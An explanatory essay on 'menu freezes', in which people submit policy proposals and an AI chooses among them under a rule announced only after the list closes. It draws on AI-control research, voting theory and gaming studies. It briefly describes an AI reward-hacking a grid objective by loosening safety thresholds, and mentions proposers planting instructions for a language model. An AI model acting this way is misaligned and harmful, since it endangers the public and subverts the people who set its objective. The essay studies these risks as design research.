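# Closing a list of policy proposals before anyone learns how an AI will choose from it

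## Letting an AI choose among policies that people propose

A menu freeze is a procedure for public policy decisions in which an artificial intelligence (AI) makes the final choice. People propose policies, and they learn how the AI will choose only after the list closes. The aim is to get people to submit policies they believe in and to prevent them from tailoring their proposals to win.

The menu is the list of policy proposals the AI may choose from. A proposer is a person or organisation that submits a policy to the menu. The selector is the AI, which may not add to the menu.

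In the more familiar arrangement, an AI drafts policies and people decide. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025), by John Hollywood, describes a small trial in which a language model drafted a strategy for reducing violent crime, presented it to simulated stakeholders and revised it to address their concerns. Hollywood considers such drafts suitable only for starting a discussion among people.

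Pressure to hand over the decision as well may grow. Schulman (2023), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, expected that once AIs could outperform people at basically all jobs, there would be strong economic incentives to let them run companies, and possibly armies and governments. He proposed that AIs ask for human approval before every consequential action, even if they must first teach the approvers the background and quiz them to check that they understood. He conceded that there would be a lot of pressure to drop this requirement because it slows everything down. With a menu, people instead settle the options beforehand, and the AI needs no further permission to pick one.

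### Why restrict an AI to human proposals

One reason to make an AI choose from a menu of policies that people propose is doubt about the AI's values. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI causes catastrophe if it maximises an objective that resembles what people want but differs from it in places, even though random or simple behaviour would have been safe. In one of the paper's examples, an AI maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages few. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the AI loosens the thresholds. This reduces outages but makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. Engineers can patch that fault once they know of it, but there are too many possible faults to list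 in advance.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that the value of one kind of outcome gives no information about the value of another. Real objectives generalise better than that, so the theorem is better read as a warning about unrestricted search than as a forecast. Marklund and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, that an AI held close to a harmless baseline can do better than the baseline even when its objective carries little information about what people want. But holding it close also limits how much good it can do. Their constraint is a penalty for straying from the baseline, so it is only analogous to a menu.

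An AI that must choose from a menu of policies people have proposed cannot enact one of its own, even if it rates that policy above everything on the menu. The intuition behind such limits, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is that finding a loophole in an objective takes more optimisation than finding the behaviour the designers wanted. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a related device, the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a set of actions such as those a human might take.

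A short calculation shows how much a menu can promise. Let V(p) be the true value of a policy p and S(p) the score that the selector gives it, and suppose that the two differ by at most ε for every policy on the menu. The selector takes the top scorer, a, when the best policy on the menu was really b. Then

V(a) ≥ S(a) − ε ≥ S(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε,

so the mistake costs at most 2ε. If scores out of 100 are never wrong by more than 3 points, the selected policy is at most 6 points worse than the best one available. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give this bound for any finite set of policies, and they warn that the errors can be larger on policies that an optimiser has gone looking for. A menu of policies that people wrote in good faith plausibly keeps ε small. Nothing guarantees it, though, and a single wildly overrated proposal is enough to make the bound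 useless.

Several recent papers examine how much freedom to give an AI when its alignment, the match between its aims and its user's, is uncertain. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) showed that someone willing to delegate any decision to an AI needs its values to match their own almost perfectly. Someone who delegates only a limited class of decisions can accept a worse match if the AI judges the facts better than they do, much as people use financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. Herrmann and colleagues also consider an AI's reach, the range of acts open to it, as a separate factor, because an AI with more options gets into situations its user would never have faced. Having the AI choose from a list of proposed policies directly reduces its reach.

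Limits on an AI can block good choices when the AI knows more than the people who set them. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, studied a designer who wants an action to match some quantity between 0 and 1. Only the AI observes the quantity, and it aims too high by an amount b, its bias. The designer can forbid any action above a cap. If the designer knows that b is 0.2, the best cap is 0.8, which reduces the average squared error from 0.04 to about 0.029. If the designer knows only that the bias has mean m and variance σ², the best cap is 1 − √(m² + σ²), provided that no possible bias exceeds the cap. For a given mean, more uncertainty about the bias therefore calls for a tighter cap, which also stops the AI from choosing a high action when it knows that one is right.

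*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) gives a medical example in which a treatment helps 4/9 of patients and harms the rest. Each patient helped counts as +1 and each patient harmed as −1. The designer fixes the share of patients to treat, and the AI picks which ones. With unrestricted information and a share of 4/9, the result is +4/9 if the AI is aligned and −4/9 if it is hostile. If the designer instead cuts the share to 1/6 and withholds any information that could single out patients with less than a one-in-three chance of benefit, the best case falls to +1/6 but the worst case improves to −1/18. A designer who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 values the unrestricted AI at −1/9, which is worse than treating nobody, and the restricted AI at +1/36.

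In all of these models, the designer sets the limits. When an AI chooses from a menu of human proposals, the limits come from outsiders who have a stake in the result.

### What a selection rule contains

The selection rule is the mechanism the selector uses to choose, together with its criteria and weights. The mechanism might be to pick the proposal with the highest total score, or to discard every proposal that fails a minimum standard and draw lots among the rest. Criteria are the qualities that earn score, such as low cost or access to jobs, and weights set how much each one counts.

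The mechanism and the weights given to the criteria can each change the outcome independently. Suppose a selector is choosing between two housing proposals. A large estate on the edge of a city scores 95 for cheapness and 40 for access to jobs, and a set of smaller blocks near the centre scores 60 and 85. If the highest weighted total wins and the criteria count equally, the central blocks win by 72.5 to 67.5. If cheapness gets 70 per cent of the weight, the estate wins by 78.5 to 67.5. If the weights stay at that level but the mechanism also eliminates any proposal scoring below 50 on either criterion, the central blocks win again. A proposer who knows that the highest total wins therefore also needs to know the criteria and weights to work out in advance which of the two to write.

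### Writing a housing policy to win

Suppose a government asks for policies to relieve a housing shortage, and proposers learn that the selector ranks proposals by cost per home, cheapest first. A charity had planned to propose mid-sized blocks of family flats near the city centre, but now it looks up what makes homes cheap. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, estimated that among subsidised American projects completed between 2011 and 2015, those with more than 100 homes cost about $85,000 less per home than those with fewer than 37. Urban sites added about $13,000 per home, and homes for older tenants cost about $7,000 less than others, possibly because they were smaller. So the charity proposes very large complexes of small flats outside the city.

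Even if every figure in the new submission is accurate, it is a strategic proposal, meaning one that a proposer submits because it is likely to win, instead of the policy the proposer thinks best. The family flats were the honest proposal, meaning the one the charity would have submitted if it could not have tailored its submission to the selection rule.

American housing agencies already run contests of roughly this kind, with human officials in charge. Developers compete for housing tax credits under scoring rules that can be very specific. One agency's list, summarised in PRRAC's *Appendix A State by State Summaries*, gives two points for each of five kinds of service near the site, including a grocery store, a pharmacy and a bank, so developers who read it know how many points a nearby bank will earn them. Soltas (2024), in *Tax Incentives and the Supply of Low-Income Housing*, studied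 these competitions and found that the subsidies add few homes on balance and mostly bring forward building that would have happened anyway. Although this finding is not evidence of gaming, it shows a gap in the imaginary call, because cost per home doesn't account for whether the home is an extra one.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart expressed the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy. Cost per home, for example, may be a fair guide to the value of proposals if the people writing them didn't know about the criterion, but a poor one if they wrote them to score well on it.

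Policies like the charity's complexes undermine the 2ε bound because their scores far exceed their value. A menu can stop an AI from searching for policies that exploit the flaws in its own objective, but it can still fill up with such policies when the proposers search for them, as happened here.

### The freeze as a timeline

A freeze closes the list of policy proposals to additions and amendments before anyone announces the rule the AI will use to choose from it.

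1. Call. The government describes the housing problem, sets a deadline and states who may submit. It says that an AI will choose, but not how.
2. Submission. Proposers write their policies and send them in.
3. Closing. At the deadline the menu closes, and from then on nobody may add a policy or amend one.
4. Announcement. The government publishes the mechanism, the criteria and the weights.
5. Selection. The selector applies the published rule to the closed menu and picks a policy.

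An ordinary grant call or public tender publishes the selection criteria with the call. European public procurement law requires this and, unless price alone decides, also requires the buyer to state in the tender documents how much weight each criterion carries, as a figure or a range. A buyer with objective reasons for not giving weights must instead list the criteria in decreasing order of importance. Submission, closing and selection then follow in the same order as in a freeze, so the only difference is that proposers know the criteria while they write.

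A government could also withhold only part of the rule. It might announce in the call that the highest score will win, but withhold the criteria and weights until after the list closes. Under either version of the freeze, everyone can read the rule before the selector applies it. This differs from opacity, which means keeping a selection rule secret from the people subject to it. The timeline doesn't specify when the government writes the rule. If it writes the rule after reading the menu, it can tailor the criteria to a favourite.

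### Where the evidence comes from

Little has been written about closing the list of proposals before anyone learns how the AI will choose. Papers on limiting an AI's discretion explain why it might be worth having the AI choose from a list, but they do not model people who write proposals to get them chosen. Evidence about that behavior has to come from other settings.

Voting theory studies a problem similar to strategic proposals, in which voters misstate their preferences because doing so helps them under the rule in force. Field experiments can compare people who know how they will be judged with people who do not. In some public tenders, bidders study the published scoring weights before they write their bids. Some projects give digital tokens to their past users and may name the qualifying behaviour only afterwards, which resembles the timing of the freeze. In political philosophy,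 the veil of ignorance is the idea that people choose more fairly when they cannot tell who will gain from the choice.

How well this applies to policy proposals depends partly on what the proposers want. A firm that bids for a contract wants to win it and will usually rewrite its bid to do so. A charity that proposes a housing policy may care mainly about housing people, which gives it less reason to replace its favourite policy with one more likely to be chosen. It still has some reason to do so, because a second-best policy that the AI chooses may house more people than a better one that it rejects.

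## What counts as an honest proposal, and what proposers must not know

A proposer has to weigh how much they like a policy against its chance of winning. Suppose they value policy p at u(p) and get nothing if some other policy wins. If p wins with probability w(p), submitting it is worth

w(p) × u(p).

If every policy a proposer could write had the same chance of winning, w(p), they would submit the one with the highest u(p). That policy is their honest proposal. When the chances differ, their best submission may be a strategic proposal, which has a lower u(p) but a high enough w(p) to make up for it.

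Under this definition, proposers who don't know the selection rule can still make dishonest proposals if they have a hunch about the rule and write to suit it. A freeze therefore can't guarantee honest proposals, but it means proposers have to estimate w(p) instead of working it out from a published rule.

### Honest proposals can be selfish or bad

A developer who owns farmland outside a city may prefer rezoning farmland to every other housing policy. Submitting that policy is honest, because u(p) represents what the proposer wants, whatever the reason. The charity that swapped its family flats for large complexes of small ones made a strategic proposal, even though its motives were unselfish.

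An honest proposal can also be a bad policy. A residents' association may sincerely believe that converting empty offices would house thousands of families, without having checked whether the buildings have enough windows. The developer, meanwhile, may come up with a better policy for strategic reasons, dropping the farmland and proposing social housing after learning that the selector rewards housing people on the waiting list. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) examined whether people game algorithms once they know how the algorithms decide, and they count some strategic responses as beneficial. They argue that gaming does social harm only when it makes the measured feature a worse guide to what the decision-maker wants. A freeze discourages useful strategic responses as well as harmful ones.

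Compromises are harder to classify. In *In Praise of Manipulation*, Dowding and van Hees (2006) discuss supporters of Ralph Nader, a minor candidate in the 2000 US presidential election, who voted for Al Gore because Nader had no real chance of winning. They call this sincere manipulation, because the voter does want Gore to win if Nader can't. Similarly, someone who buys beer because they can't afford champagne hasn't lied about which they prefer. By that standard, most strategic proposals are sincere too. For example, the charity that submits the cheap complexes does want the government to build them. An insincere proposal would be a decoy, such as a very expensive scheme that someone submits to make another one look cheap.

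A menu needs a different test of honesty. Suppose a charity would like 5,000 homes but proposes 500. The proposal is honest if the available money would pay for no more, because the charity has adapted to a fact about the world. It is strategic if the money would pay for 5,000 and the charity proposes 500 because it expects the selector to favour small schemes. The charity deceives nobody in either case, but the strategic proposal does harm by leaving an option off the menu. A policy that its only proposer withholds cannot be chosen, whereas Nader stayed on the ballot however many of his supporters deserted him.

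### Five things a government can withhold

According to Dowding and van Hees, people can generally manipulate a vote only if they know their own preferences, everyone else's preferences and how the voting mechanism works. A freeze hides the mechanism, and a government can choose how much of it to hide. The table runs from the most secrecy to the least. Each row assumes that the government also withholds everything in the rows below it.

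| What the government withholds | What proposers can no longer do |
|---|---|
| That any selection will happen | Write for this contest at all |
| That an AI will select | Write for a machine reader in particular |
| The mechanism | Work out whether they need the top score or only a passing one |
| The criteria | Look up which features earn points |
| The weights | Give up one criterion for another that counts for more |

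To hide that any selection will happen, a government would have to build the menu from policies already published for other reasons, in party manifestos or think-tank reports. The writers could not have tailored these to a contest they had never heard of, although they may well have tailored them to voters or donors. The menu would probably be uneven, since nobody would have asked the writers for costings, and some writers might object to being included.

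If proposers know about the contest but expect a human panel, they have no reason to try tricks that work only on machines, such as planting instructions in the text for a language model to read. But a government would be misleading people if it let them think officials would decide, and it could hardly keep the secret beyond the first round. Under the freeze described earlier, the call for proposals does state that an AI will choose.

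Hiding the mechanism matters because different mechanisms reward different adjustments. If the selector draws lots among proposals that meet a minimum standard, a proposer can keep their favourite policy and change it just enough to pass. If the highest score wins, they have to beat every other proposal, which may take a quite different policy.

In the housing example, most of the damage came from knowing the criteria, but criteria are hard to hide completely. In *Are the criteria for reviewing the proposals published?*, the Berlin University Alliance tells applicants that they are not. It adds that the instructions for the project outline contain the criteria implicitly, and strongly recommends reading those instructions. A housing call with a box for cost per home would reveal that cost matters. To avoid this, the government could ask for every figure the selector might conceivably use,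 or leave the format open.

Withholding only the weights has the best-developed theory behind it, though the theory is about employees. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) modelled a worker who has two tasks and alone knows which is easier for them. When the employer announces how much each task pays, the worker puts too much effort into the easier one. If the employer instead commits to picking at random between two pay schedules, each favouring a different task, a risk-averse worker divides their effort more evenly to insure against the wrong schedule coming up. Jeremy Bentham had argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they could not foresee which part the examiners would test. Under the random choice, the worker bears more risk and wants higher pay for it. Ederer and colleagues proved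 that some announced schedule does better than the random choice if the worker is not risk-averse enough or has no private knowledge about the tasks, or if the employer has little need for balance between them.

In this model, hiding the weights encourages balanced proposals, which aren't necessarily honest ones. The housing estate on the edge of the city, scored earlier, got 95 for cheapness and 40 for access to jobs. A compromise that scored 75 on both would get 75 whatever the weights, while the estate could get anything from 40 to 95. A cautious proposer who thinks the estate is the better proposal might therefore submit the compromise.

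A leak about how the AI will choose matters more the more easily people can act on it. Cofone and Strandburg argue that people can game decision algorithms in only a narrow range of situations, because the algorithms mostly use data about behaviour, so people would have to change how they behave. For example, someone who wants a better credit score may have to pay their bills differently for years. Their argument is less reassuring for a list of policy proposals, since a proposer can rewrite a policy in an afternoon.

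### Guessing the rule

Take a proposer who is choosing between an honest policy H, which they value at 10, and a tuned policy G, which they value at 6. The numbers are invented for illustration. The government will use one of two selection rules. Under rule A, H would win with probability 0.2 and G with probability 0.8. Under rule B, H would win with probability 0.6 and G with probability 0.1. Multiplying values by probabilities gives what each submission is worth:

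| | Government announces A | Government announces B | Proposer thinks A and B equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit H | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Submit G | 4.8 | 0.6 | 2.7 |

If the government announces rule A, the proposer does better with G. If it keeps the rule secret and the proposer considers the rules equally likely, H has the higher expected value, so the secrecy works. This depends on the proposer's beliefs. Let p be the probability they give to rule A. The expected value of H is then 6 − 4p and that of G is 0.6 + 4.2p, and the two are equal when p = 5.4/8.2, or about 0.66. A proposer who is more than 66 per cent confident that the rule is A will submit G even if the government keeps the rule secret.

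The threshold also depends on how much the proposer values a rival's policy, which so far has been 0. If they value it at 3, winning with H gains them 7 and winning with G gains them only 3, and the threshold rises to about 0.80. If they dread it and value it at −5, the threshold falls to about 0.58. So a charity that would be fairly content with other people's housing schemes is easier to keep honest than a campaign group that is trying to stop one.

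A firm that cares only about winning is a still harder case. If it gives A a 50 per cent chance, H wins 40 per cent of the time and G wins 45 per cent, so the firm submits G. It keeps submitting G until the probability it gives A drops below about 0.45. The firm hardly has an honest proposal to reveal, since it would be equally happy to win with either policy.

Proposers can form beliefs about the AI's selection rule from the wording of the call, from what the government has rewarded before, or from their guesses about what an AI is likely to reward. Freezing the list protects honest proposals best when the plausible rules would favor different proposals and proposers have no good reason to expect one rule over the others.

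### Voters who do not know the voting method

The closest formal study of a hidden selection rule is about elections. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result in voting theory, covers methods that always elect a single winner from three or more candidates. Unless such a method lets one voter dictate the result, or can elect a candidate whom everyone ranks below some other, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. In these situations, the voter knows how everyone else votes and which method will count the votes. Holliday and Pacuit (2019), in *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method*, study a voter who still knows how everyone else votes but knows only that the method comes from a certain set. The organiser fixes the method before the vote and announces it afterwards.

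They studied 11 methods. Plurality elects the candidate with the most first places. Borda gives points for each place in a ranking, for example 2, 1 and 0 with three candidates. Hare keeps removing the candidates with the fewest first places until somebody has a majority. Baldwin, Strict Nanson and Weak Nanson keep removing candidates with low Borda scores. Condorcet elects the candidate who would beat each of the others head to head, and declares a tie among all the candidates if there is none. The other four are Copeland, MaxMin, Coombs and plurality with a runoff.

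Whether uncertainty deters a voter depends on how much assurance they want before they misreport, so Holliday and Pacuit used three definitions:

- Sure manipulation: the false ranking leads to a better result under every method in the set.
- Safe manipulation: the false ranking never leads to a worse result, and it leads to a better one under at least one method.
- Expected manipulation: given the odds of each method, the false ranking is more likely to improve the result than to worsen it.

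A computer program counted the combinations of rankings in small elections that gave at least one voter an incentive to misreport. With three candidates and four voters, the share was 25 per cent if everyone knew that the method was Borda and 15 per cent if they knew that it was Strict Nanson. If voters knew only that it was one of the two, no voter could be sure of gaining by misreporting. Holliday and Pacuit proved that this holds for three candidates and four or more voters, and that three similar pairs of methods have the same property.

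With three candidates, any false ranking that improves the Borda result for the voter leaves the same candidate in last place and keeps the other two in the voter's true order. Strict Nanson removes the last-placed candidate and then chooses between the other two by majority, so the false ranking doesn't change its result.

Other pairs of methods only reduce the problem. With three candidates and seven voters, the share for plurality was 29 per cent, and it fell to 9 per cent when voters thought the method could be either plurality or Hare. But it was also 9 per cent for Hare alone, so an organiser willing to use Hare could have announced it and got the same result.

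In larger elections the protection can fail. Suppose four voters rank four candidates. One voter's true ranking is a, b, c, d, another's is b, d, c, a, and the other two both have c, a, b, d. If everyone is honest, c wins under all the methods except Condorcet. If the first voter instead submits b, d, c, a, all ten of those methods give a tie between b and c, which this voter prefers to a win for c, so the false ranking helps whichever of the ten the organiser has in mind. Holliday and Pacuit showed that examples like this can be built with as many candidates and voters as one likes.

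Voters who settle for safe manipulation are harder to deter, and uncertainty about the voting method can even encourage them. With three candidates and seven voters, someone unsure whether the method is Borda or Hare has a safe manipulation in more cases than someone who knows it is Borda or someone who knows it is Hare. Uncertainty between some other pairs of methods does reduce the opportunities. With six voters, for example, someone unsure whether the method is Coombs or Hare has fewer than someone who knows it is Coombs or someone who knows it is Hare.

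Under the expected standard, lengthening the list of possible methods can restore an incentive to submit a false ranking. In one of the paper's examples, a false ranking gets a voter a better winner under Hare and a worse one under Borda, so at even odds it isn't worth submitting. Baldwin gives the same results as Hare in this case, so if it is added to the list, the false ranking helps the voter under two of the three methods.

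Voters may also infer the voting rule from the secrecy itself. With six voters, an organiser who plans to use Borda can reduce safe manipulation by leaving Hare open as a possibility, but an organiser who plans to use Hare does not reduce it by leaving Borda open. A shrewd voter who hears that the rule will be one of the two can therefore infer that it is Borda.

The necessary calculations usually aren't too hard for most people. In *Manipulation Under Voting Rule Uncertainty*, Elkind and Erdélyi studied how hard it is to find a ballot that makes a chosen candidate win under every method on a list. If the list is any combination drawn from nearly all the standard methods that a single voter can easily manipulate one at a time, a fast algorithm can find that voter such a ballot if one exists. Often none does, as Holliday and Pacuit's percentages show, but a voter with a computer can check.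 Elkind and Erdélyi also point out that unannounced rules are already in use, for instance when a university department asks its graduate students to rank job candidates and doesn't tell them how the hiring committee will use the rankings.

### From ranking options to writing them

As with voters, not knowing the rule deters proposers from an adjustment that helps under one plausible rule and hurts under another, but the percentages for voters don't apply to proposers. A voter with three candidates has only five false rankings to choose from, while a proposer can write any policy, including one that does fairly well under every rule they can think of. Proposers also have little reason to limit themselves to sure gains. The proposer choosing between H and G took a gamble, which is closer to expected manipulation, except that they also considered how much they could gain or lose.

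Some adjustments to a proposal help it under nearly any selection rule, just as the ballot worked under ten voting methods. A proposer who understates a scheme's cost or exaggerates the evidence for it will probably gain whether the selector gives most weight to price, speed or public support. Freezing the list doesn't prevent this, so someone still has to check the facts in the proposals.

Research on participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on projects for their city to fund, comes closer to a menu because it models the people who write the projects. In *Strategic Cost Selection in Participatory Budgeting*, Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2024) let each group decide how much money to ask for, and assume that a bigger budget makes a better project. In one example, the city has 10 units of money, one group has two supporters, and the other has three. If the city goes through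 projects in order of support, funding each one that still fits the budget, the more popular group can ask for all 10 units and get them. If the city ranks projects by supporters per unit of cost, the groups end up asking for 4 and 6 units respectively.

Suppose the popular group doesn't know which of these rules the city will use, and expects the other group to ask for 4. If it asks for 6, it gets 6 under both rules. If it asks for 10, it gets all 10 under the first rule and nothing under the second, so it does better by asking for 10 only if it thinks the first rule is more than 60 per cent likely. Its honest proposal is the big project, which needs all 10. If it thinks the two rules are equally likely, it will submit the smaller project instead, although it would have submitted the big one if the city had announced the first rule. Hiding the rule can therefore lead to strategic proposals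 as well as prevent them.

Proposers may also not know what others have submitted, which is a separate protection. According to *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), a voter who knows nothing about the other votes can't safely gain by misreporting under Borda with fixed tie-breaking. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) explains that under many voting rules, a voter must know a significant portion of the other votes to be certain that a lie won't backfire. Holliday and Pacuit's voters know all the other votes, so their results probably understate how well uncertainty deters lying when people know neither the other votes nor the voting rule. A government could get some of this protection by keeping submissions sealed until the menu closes.

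Proposers can also manipulate a contest by withholding a project. *Project Submission Games in Participatory Budgeting* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an environmental group with a popular park project that would cost €50,000 and two less popular ones at €30,000 each. The city has €75,000 and funds projects in order of support. If the group withholds the popular park, it gets the other two funded and receives €60,000 instead of €50,000, but residents can't vote for the park they like best.

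To see how often proposers would gain by withholding projects, the researchers took 187 real budget votes with up to ten projects each and assigned the projects at random to imaginary proposers. With two proposers, submitting everything was an equilibrium in 133 of the 187 cases, meaning that neither could gain by withholding a project while the other submitted all of theirs. With five proposers, this was true in 130 of 140 cases. Even fully informed proposers therefore often had no reason to withhold projects, although in this model they could not rewrite them. Where withholding benefited a proposer, the number of residents who got at least one project they had approved fell by 16 to 18 per cent on average.

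The same experiments suggest that proposers need very little information to plan their submissions. When they used a random 1 per cent of the ballots, the largest change in any proposer's payoff was typically only 11 to 21 per cent, compared with planning from full information. In roughly half to two thirds of cases, no proposer's payoff changed at all. Ballots determine the result of a budget vote much as criteria and weights determine a selector's choice, so proposers might learn most of what they want to know from a few leaked scores from a trial run.

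## Evidence that people submit different things once they know how they will be judged

The voting and budgeting models assume that people who learn a selection rule will act on it. The evidence that they do comes from similar settings: welfare interviews, business grants, job applications and academic papers. How much people learned about the judging varied widely. Colombian officials got the full scoring formula, while participants in several recent experiments learned only that an AI would judge them.

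### Colombia's poverty index

In the early 1990s, Colombia began directing social spending at poor households. Local officials interviewed families about their housing, utilities, schooling and income, and software turned the answers into a score from 0 for the poorest to 100 for the least poor. In urban areas, families who scored 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but each municipality decided when to hold interviews and processed the answers itself.

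*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) studied the records of about 18 million urban residents from 1994 to 2003. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. If nobody tampers with the scores, about as many people should score just above the cutoff of 47 as just below it. Until 1998, any gap between the two groups was too noisy to distinguish from zero. From then on, far more people scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap kept growing.

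Most of the recorded scores matched what the formula gives for the recorded answers, so the tampering was mostly in the answers. Camacho and Conover looked for municipalities where unusually many families had given almost the same answers in the same month, and flagged about 415,000 people. Of these, 97 per cent scored below the cutoff, compared with 50 per cent of people in a 1993 national survey. Ninety-one per cent of those flagged were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but were all recorded with the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and a score of 31.

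Other explanations fit the data badly. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody gained from a low score, show no jump at 47, which counts against Colombia's 1999 recession as the cause. The jump also wasn't the result of officials moving on to poorer neighbourhoods. It was larger in places where mayoral contests had been close, but only in the six months before a mayoral election, which suggests that politicians were after votes. By a rough estimate, three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified.

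Before officials had the formula, politicians gamed the index in another way. The number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections between 1994 and 1997, with no obvious spikes after 1998. Many people believed then that an interview was enough to qualify them for benefits, so a mayor could win support by sending out interviewers. Not knowing the formula had therefore redirected some of the gaming as well as limiting it.

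Camacho and Conover model a politician who can use both tactics. Let n be the share of interviews that the politician holds before an election, and p the share of people above the cutoff whose scores the politician lowers. F is the share of people who really are at or below the cutoff, and η and c set how steeply the costs of early interviews and of cheating rise. The politician's best choices then satisfy

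p / n = (η / c) × (1 − F) / F.

If half the population is below the cutoff, the right-hand side is η/c. Releasing the formula made cheating easier, which lowers c. If c falls to a quarter of its old value, the politician cheats four times as much relative to holding early interviews. But in this model a lower c increases cheating (p) and leaves interviews (n) unchanged, so it can't explain why the election-time interviews stopped. They probably stopped because voters had learned that they needed a low score and no longer valued an interview for its own sake.

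This evidence is mostly encouraging for closing the list before anyone learns the selection rule. Keeping the formula from officials probably prevented a lot of tampering. Until they learned it, they relied on the timing of interviews, which did less harm because a well-timed interview can still produce an accurate score. Proposers who don't know the selection rule may likewise put effort into what they guess counts, such as longer or more numerous submissions.

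The Colombian study is limited as evidence about secrecy because it isn't an experiment and has no comparison group of municipalities that never received the formula. Voters were also learning about the cutoff in the same years, so the effect of their knowledge is hard to separate from the effect of municipalities having the formula. Tampering with scores is also fraud, whereas every figure in a strategic proposal can be true. Some people who would never falsify an interview might readily rewrite a policy, in which case the study's figures understate the problem.

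For the second round of the index, which began in 2003, the government changed the questionnaire and kept the new formula secret. Individuals still manipulated the index in that round, according to work by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that Camacho and Conover cite.

### Neighbours ranking each other in Amravati

In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020) tested what happens when people's answers start to affect who gets money. They recruited 1,345 owners of very small businesses, such as tailors and grocers, in the Indian city of Amravati and put them in groups of about five neighbours. Each person ranked everyone in the group, including themselves, on household income, assets, business profits and other measures, and on who would gain most from a $100 grant. A lottery then gave grants to a third of the owners.

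The neighbours knew a great deal about each other. In the version published in 2022, Hussam and colleagues estimate that a grant raised the average owner's monthly profits by 9.4 per cent of the grant's value. For owners whom their neighbours had ranked in the top third, they put the increase at between 24 and 30 per cent.

To test whether people would still share this knowledge honestly when it mattered, the researchers told half the groups that the rankings were only for research and the other half that whoever came top in a ranking would get extra lottery tickets. The stakes were small, since everyone already had 20 tickets and could gain at most four more, although participants didn't know how many extra tickets were on offer. The researchers compared the rankings with what the owners had reported about themselves in an earlier survey.

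The working paper found that the rankings matched the survey answers 24 to 35 per cent less well when grants were at stake. J-PAL's *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*, a summary of the same experiment, puts the drop at 30 to 34 per cent. The researchers had hoped that making people rank their neighbours against each other would keep them more honest than letting them place everyone in the top fifth of the community, but they found no clear difference in how much accuracy fell under the two methods.

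The groups without stakes resemble proposers who don't know that any selection will happen, because they knew about the lottery but thought their answers wouldn't affect it. The groups with stakes knew that their answers counted and how. Under a freeze, proposers know that their submissions count but not how the AI will choose. The experiment had no group in that position, so a freeze might recover much less than the third of accuracy that was lost in Amravati.

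When grants were at stake, small payments for honesty more than doubled the accuracy of people's rankings of others and, the researchers estimated, corrected nearly all of the distortion. The researchers scored answers with the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, a formula that compares each person's report with other people's, so it works even when nobody can check the truth. They didn't explain the formula to participants, and told them only that people who reported their true beliefs would earn an extra 100 rupees on average, about two thirds of a day's wage.

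People's rankings of themselves became 23 per cent less accurate when grants were at stake, and neither the payments nor letting neighbours see the rankings improved them. Letting neighbours see the rankings doubled the accuracy of people's rankings of others when nothing was at stake, but had no significant effect when grants were at stake.

Submitting a policy proposal is more like ranking yourself than ranking someone else, because only the proposer knows which policy they would have submitted otherwise. Payments of this kind would probably do little to make proposals honest. They might be more useful for checking proposals, for example by paying builders to say whether the costs in a housing proposal are realistic. Still, the experiment shows that people will respond to a scoring rule they haven't seen if they believe it rewards honesty. A government that wanted the same response would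 need a selection rule that rewards honesty, and would have to convince proposers that it does.

Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in their replication *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reran the original code on the original data and reproduced all the tables. They found one coding error, in a comparison between the neighbours' rankings and predictions from the owners' characteristics, but it does not affect the result about stakes. They also found that both men and women favoured close friends in their rankings, and that men favoured family members, though the evidence that women did so was weak.

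Masetto and Ubfal collected no new data, so the result about stakes still rests on one experiment in one city. The most useful ranking in that experiment was of who would gain most from a grant, but the sample was too small to test it with grants at stake. Hussam and colleagues suggest that the top third's monthly return would have fallen from 26 to about 17 per cent, but this assumes that the ranking would have lost a third of its accuracy, as the other rankings did.

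### Knowing only that the judge is an AI

Under the freeze described earlier, the call for proposals says that an AI will choose. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found in *AI assessment changes human behavior* that knowing this alone changes how people present themselves. In 12 studies with 13,342 participants, people who expected an AI to assess them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human.

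In one of the studies, people who did not expect to be assessed described how they approach tasks, and they averaged 5.42 on a seven-point scale of analytical thinking. The average was 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for people who expected an AI, which is more than twice as far from the baseline. Participants who came back at least four days later and faced the other kind of assessor changed their answers to match. If an employer wanted candidates who scored above 6, 27 per cent of the participants would have got the job with an AI assessor but not with a human one.

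The effect also appeared when something real was at stake. To compete for places in a pool of research participants, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the analytical attributes add up to about 18 for someone who favours neither kind, and a lower total means more emphasis on analysis. The median total was 18 for people who expected a human judge and 16 for those who expected an algorithm.

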